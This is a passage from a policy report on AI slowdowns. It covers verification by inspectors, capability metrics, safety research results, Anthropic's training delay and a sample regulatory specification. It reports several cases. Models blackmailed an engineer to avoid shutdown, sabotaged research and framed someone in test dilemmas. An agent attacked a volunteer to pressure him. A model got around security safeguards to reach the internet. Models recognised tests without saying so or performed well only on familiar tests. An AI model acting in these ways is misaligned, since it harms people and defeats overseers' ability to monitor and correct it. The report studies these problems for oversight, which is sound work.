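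The comparison with warheads is only partly convincing. A warhead is easy to recognise, but an inspector who reads about a new training method has to judge whether it is dangerous, and the two countries may disagree. Inspectors inside the leading companies would also miss research done elsewhere, so governments would still need whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find secret projects.

Armies and intelligence agencies will be less willing than companies to admit foreign inspectors. MIRI's draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which other countries may consider unfair. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons. Harack also thinks governments could make later agreements easier by investing now in cheaper verification methods that reveal fewer secrets.

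Inspecting research creates another problem, raised in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. If inspectors from both countries learned of an algorithm that could produce superintelligence on a few chips, both governments would have it, and each could run it in secret. Research inspections can therefore support a treaty only while dangerous AI needs more chips than a government can hide.

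## Measuring results and deciding when to end the slowdown

Officials eventually have to extend, tighten or lift any limit on AI. To decide, they need to know whether AI's capabilities grew more slowly, whether people did the work that the delay was for, and whether the risk fell. If capabilities grew more slowly but safety teams got little done, the teams probably need better management more than they need extra time. If the teams finished everything they had planned but new models are as dangerous as before, they planned the wrong work. If the risk fell while capabilities grew at the old pace, the limit did not slow AI and may not have been necessary.

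| Question | Indicators | How they can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did capability growth slow? | Time horizons, capability indices, audited shares of compute | Tests become too easy; companies mislabel research |
| Did the planned work get done? | Dated goals, each with a test agreed in advance | Companies choose easy goals or grade themselves |
| Did risk fall? | Attempts to steal weights, planted sabotage, behaviour in new situations | Developers train for the test; models recognise it |

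### Capability growth

An agency has to choose a baseline before the limits begin, because the choice can determine whether the slowdown appears to have worked. A law that halved the growth rate of time horizons would lengthen their doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2, almost exactly the trend from 2019 to 2025. Measured against that older trend, a successful slowdown would appear to have achieved nothing. According to Mowshowitz, METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed uses a more recent baseline, March 2024 to October 2025.

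In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so these tasks are becoming less useful for distinguishing between strong models. Cotra (2026) describes an early case in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had nearly saturated the test.

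Harder tests are expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Anthropic spends about a hundred times that on compute and infrastructure every day, so a government could afford it. But developing the tasks also takes time, and they may become too easy for models within months.

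Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

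An agency that replaces its tests during a slowdown also risks mistaking a change in test difficulty for a change in the speed of AI progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both steps are tenfold. Evaluators should therefore run old and new tests side by side for a while.

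These uncertainties limit how soon anyone can see an effect. Suppose a law halves the growth rate of time horizons, starting from 27 hours. After three months, the best model would have a horizon of 36 hours instead of 48. That difference is far too small to detect with an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6. After a year, the horizon would be 86 hours instead of 272, a difference that should be visible.

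Audits of how companies divide their compute can show within weeks whether they are obeying a cap, but not whether the cap is slowing AI progress. If research compute falls as required but time horizons keep doubling at the old rate, better methods or automated researchers are probably making up for the lost compute.

Progress can also differ between kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agency should report progress on easily checked tasks separately from progress on tasks that are harder to check. AI reaching human level at choosing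 research directions, for example, would matter a great deal even if coding scores had stopped rising.

### Planned work

Companies already track some of their safety work in a form that a government could copy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal set in February 2026, with a deadline of January 1, 2027. The company wanted an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find such weaknesses. Anthropic said in advance that it would judge success by comparing the two sets of findings, and that it was moderately confident of succeeding. It built an automated system and declared the goal complete on October 6, almost three months early.

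This goal is useful because it has a deadline and an agreed comparison. Its main weakness is that Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result, so a law would need to require an outsider to judge the result.

A count of completed tasks is much less informative. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Constantin. We can't tell from that number how many issues remain or whether a skilled thief could still copy the company's weights. An agency could test the defenses by hiring a team to try to copy the weights.

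### What safety research has achieved in a year or less

The best-documented example of what safety researchers can do in a few months is Anthropic's work on AI agents that misbehave to reach a goal. In 2025 Anthropic put models from several developers into fictional dilemmas, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced this behaviour in its own models.

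Researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each copy misbehaved in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. The amount of data is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas similar to the test | 30 million | 15% |
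| The same kind of dilemma, with the model explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| More data of that kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data worked as well as a dataset 28 times the size that resembled the test, even though the model in the advice data only talks to a user and takes no actions. The quality of the answers mattered most. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), misbehaviour rose to 19%.

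In a separate experiment, a model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after it was trained on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The benefits of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

A good test score can be a misleading measure of risk. Training on dilemmas similar to those in a test improved the score, but not the results of separate automated audits that covered other kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such data, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained without that data. A regulator therefore needs tests that developers have not seen, and should be suspicious if a model does much better on familiar tests than on new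 ones.

Anthropic made most of these changes between the releases of Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Six months was enough for one company to largely eliminate one known failure in its tests. This was a favourable case, because researchers could reproduce the failure at will and easily try many fixes. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and don't know whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable. They also say their audits cannot rule out catastrophic behaviour.

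More capable agents have since caused new problems. After a volunteer rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind (Anthropic, 2026). Safety researchers may therefore spend each year just keeping up with such problems, unless capabilities grow more slowly too.

Research on models' internal workings has also become more practical. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of neural networks, but now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult to reach, and the company needs help now with investigating misbehaviour and monitoring its models. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

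One reason to hurry is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

A possible substitute is to translate a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe the activity in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. During an audit of Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. By December, Anthropic was basing some of its production monitors on such tools, though Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough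 to be the main line of defence.

Lindsey also warns that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* is more optimistic, with experiments showing that training can carry over to very different situations. But those experiments involved older models and a few kinds of misbehaviour, whereas Lindsey describes wider and more recent experience. The evidence suggests that a one-year slowdown could produce better monitors and fixes for known failures, but gives little reason to expect that a year would be enough to align systems far more capable than today's.

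An 18-month project would also outlast a one-year slowdown. Researchers might be tempted to return to more ambitious work if the slowdown were longer, but time alone may not solve the problems that made them give it up.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's postponement of its next large training run from November to January is a small real example of buying time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay saying that the company had decided to require better alignment and weight protection than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, by contrast, delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

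Customers could still use Anthropic's current models, and research on new methods continued. But the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams to alignment and other safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

This transfer may matter more than the delay. A hundred people do about 12 person-years of work in six weeks, but 100 person-years if they stay in their new jobs for a year. The transfer also takes experienced people, including several of the most senior leaders, away from capability research. Lifland's estimate that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days doesn't include either effect.

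Outsiders will be able to see whether training starts in January, if Anthropic announces it, and how the finished model performs on published tests. They cannot see what standard the company set for itself or how close it was to meeting that standard in November, and they cannot tell how much of the improvement would have happened without the delay. Since Anthropic can extend the delay, it decides for itself when it has done enough.

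Even evaluators with good access may be unable to publish much of what they learn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate concern in a slowdown, but the redactions leave readers to take much of the reasoning on trust.

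Anthropic could easily make its delay more informative. Before January, it could give METR's embedded staff a written list of the security and alignment results it requires, and let them publish which ones it had achieved. It could do this without revealing its training methods.

### Rules for ending a slowdown

A fixed end date is the simplest rule, because nobody has to judge how safe a model is. But the slowdown then ends on that date even if the safety work has failed, and a company that dislikes the limit can wait for it to expire.

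People who consider the danger extreme would rather wait for strong evidence of safety. Lifland wants to prevent AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. Mowshowitz summarises Paul Christiano's call for a pause as having a similar condition but no threshold.

A legal standard has to be more precise, and testing alone cannot prove that a model meets it. If evaluators run n independent tests and see no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 tasks, they need about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even below that rate, a company whose agents perform a million tasks a day could have up to 100 failures a day. These calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use and that the model cannot recognise them as tests.

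A risk limit, such as the AI Futures Project's 1% a month, does not require certainty but depends on estimates that evaluators do not yet produce. By December, the group itself argued that pacing based on safety cases was not the right method for now.

Periodic renewal forces officials to review the evidence again, and the result often depends on what happens if they cannot agree. Suppose a three-year slowdown is justified throughout, but each vote to renew it has a 10% chance of failing. If the limit expires unless renewed every three months, its chance of surviving all 12 votes is 0.9^12, or 28%. With three annual votes, the chance is 73%. If the limit instead continues until officials vote to lift it, it will probably last long enough, but a determined minority could keep it in place for years after it has stopped being useful.

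A company that pauses alone can also base its decision to resume on what its rivals do. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that the company stop capability research, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if the pause does not lead others to pause. Irving concedes that companies are not used to acting on such ambiguous evidence. For example, a rival may promise to pause soon, or stop only its largest runs. The company could reduce the ambiguity by setting a deadline and specifying the evidence it would accept, such as an auditor's confirmation that at least one rival had stopped.

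Some critics fear that a temporary limit will become permanent. Officials who lift a limit too early may be blamed for a disaster, but few people will blame them if keeping it delays a medicine by years. Leicht worries instead that developers could halt and then have to resume in a worse position if rivals caught up in the meantime.

Supporters of a slowdown fear that it will end too early, because companies have billions of dollars at stake and can improve their scores on familiar tests without making their models much safer. A law can set a maximum length for the general limit and still address this fear by keeping separate restrictions on any company that fails a safety test.

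### A completed specification

The policy below specifies everything drafters must settle before a slowdown begins. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real agency would have to measure its own baselines.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether AI agents can do alignment research without sabotaging it, and make model weights hard to steal |
| Companies covered | American developers that spent over $1 billion on AI research in the past year |
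| Capabilities covered | Models more capable than the best one in use on the first day |
| Limit | At most 15% of compute for capability research, down from 60% |
| Required work | At least 15% of compute for safety research, using the best models already in use |
| Length | 12 months; the regulator may extend it once, by six months |
| Who decides | A federal regulator, after outside evaluators publish their findings |
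| Early review | A foreign developer comes within two months of the leading American company |

Evaluators repeat the same measurements at 3, 6 and 12 months, using new cases each time that the companies have not seen.

| Indicator | Baseline | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | If a company misses the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for capability research | 60% | 15% | 15% | 15% | A fine, and a cap of 10% for the next three months |
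| Time horizon of its best model | 27 hours | 36 hours (no penalty) | At most 48 hours | At most 86 hours | A 90-day waiting period for new models |
| Planted sabotage that its monitors catch | 50% | 60% | 80% | 95% | People must approve every change that AI agents make to safety research |
| Successful attempts to steal weights, out of ten | 8 | 6 | 3 | 0 | No training of more capable models until it passes |
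| Serious misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations | 6% | 5% | 3% | 1% | No use of more capable models in AI research until it passes |

The limits on time horizons allow half the present rate of growth. By the formula for a sudden cut in compute, a fourfold cut slows progress by a factor of about 2.6 if b is 1. The targets require only a factor of 2, which leaves some margin for companies' growing stock of chips. Exceeding the three-month figure carries no penalty because evaluators could not reliably distinguish a time horizon of 36 hours from one of 48.

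The safety measurements are uncertain too. If monitors catch 190 of 200 planted cases, their true success rate is probably between 91% and 97%. Ten failed attempts to steal the weights are weaker evidence, since a thief with a 26% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all ten about 5% of the time. Evaluators should therefore continue these attempts after the company passes.

If the companies meet every target at month 12, the regulator raises the cap by five percentage points a month until it reaches 60% after nine months. This spreads out the jump in capability. Evaluators keep testing, and the regulator stops the increases if misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations rises above 2%.

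If a company misses a safety target, the regulator can extend the cap for everyone by six months. The company must first explain what it will do differently, particularly if its results have hardly improved since month 6. After 18 months the cap ends unless Congress votes to renew it, but the restrictions in the last column still apply to any company that has not passed.

Suppose one company reaches month 12 with a time horizon of 80 hours, monitors that catch 96% of planted sabotage, and no stolen weights. Its best model misbehaves in 0.5% of published tests but in 4% of unfamiliar situations. The slowdown has worked and the company has done most of the planned work, but the gap between the two rates suggests that it trained the model for the published tests, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. The regulator should extend the cap, and the company should spend the six months on training methods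 that carry over to new situations.
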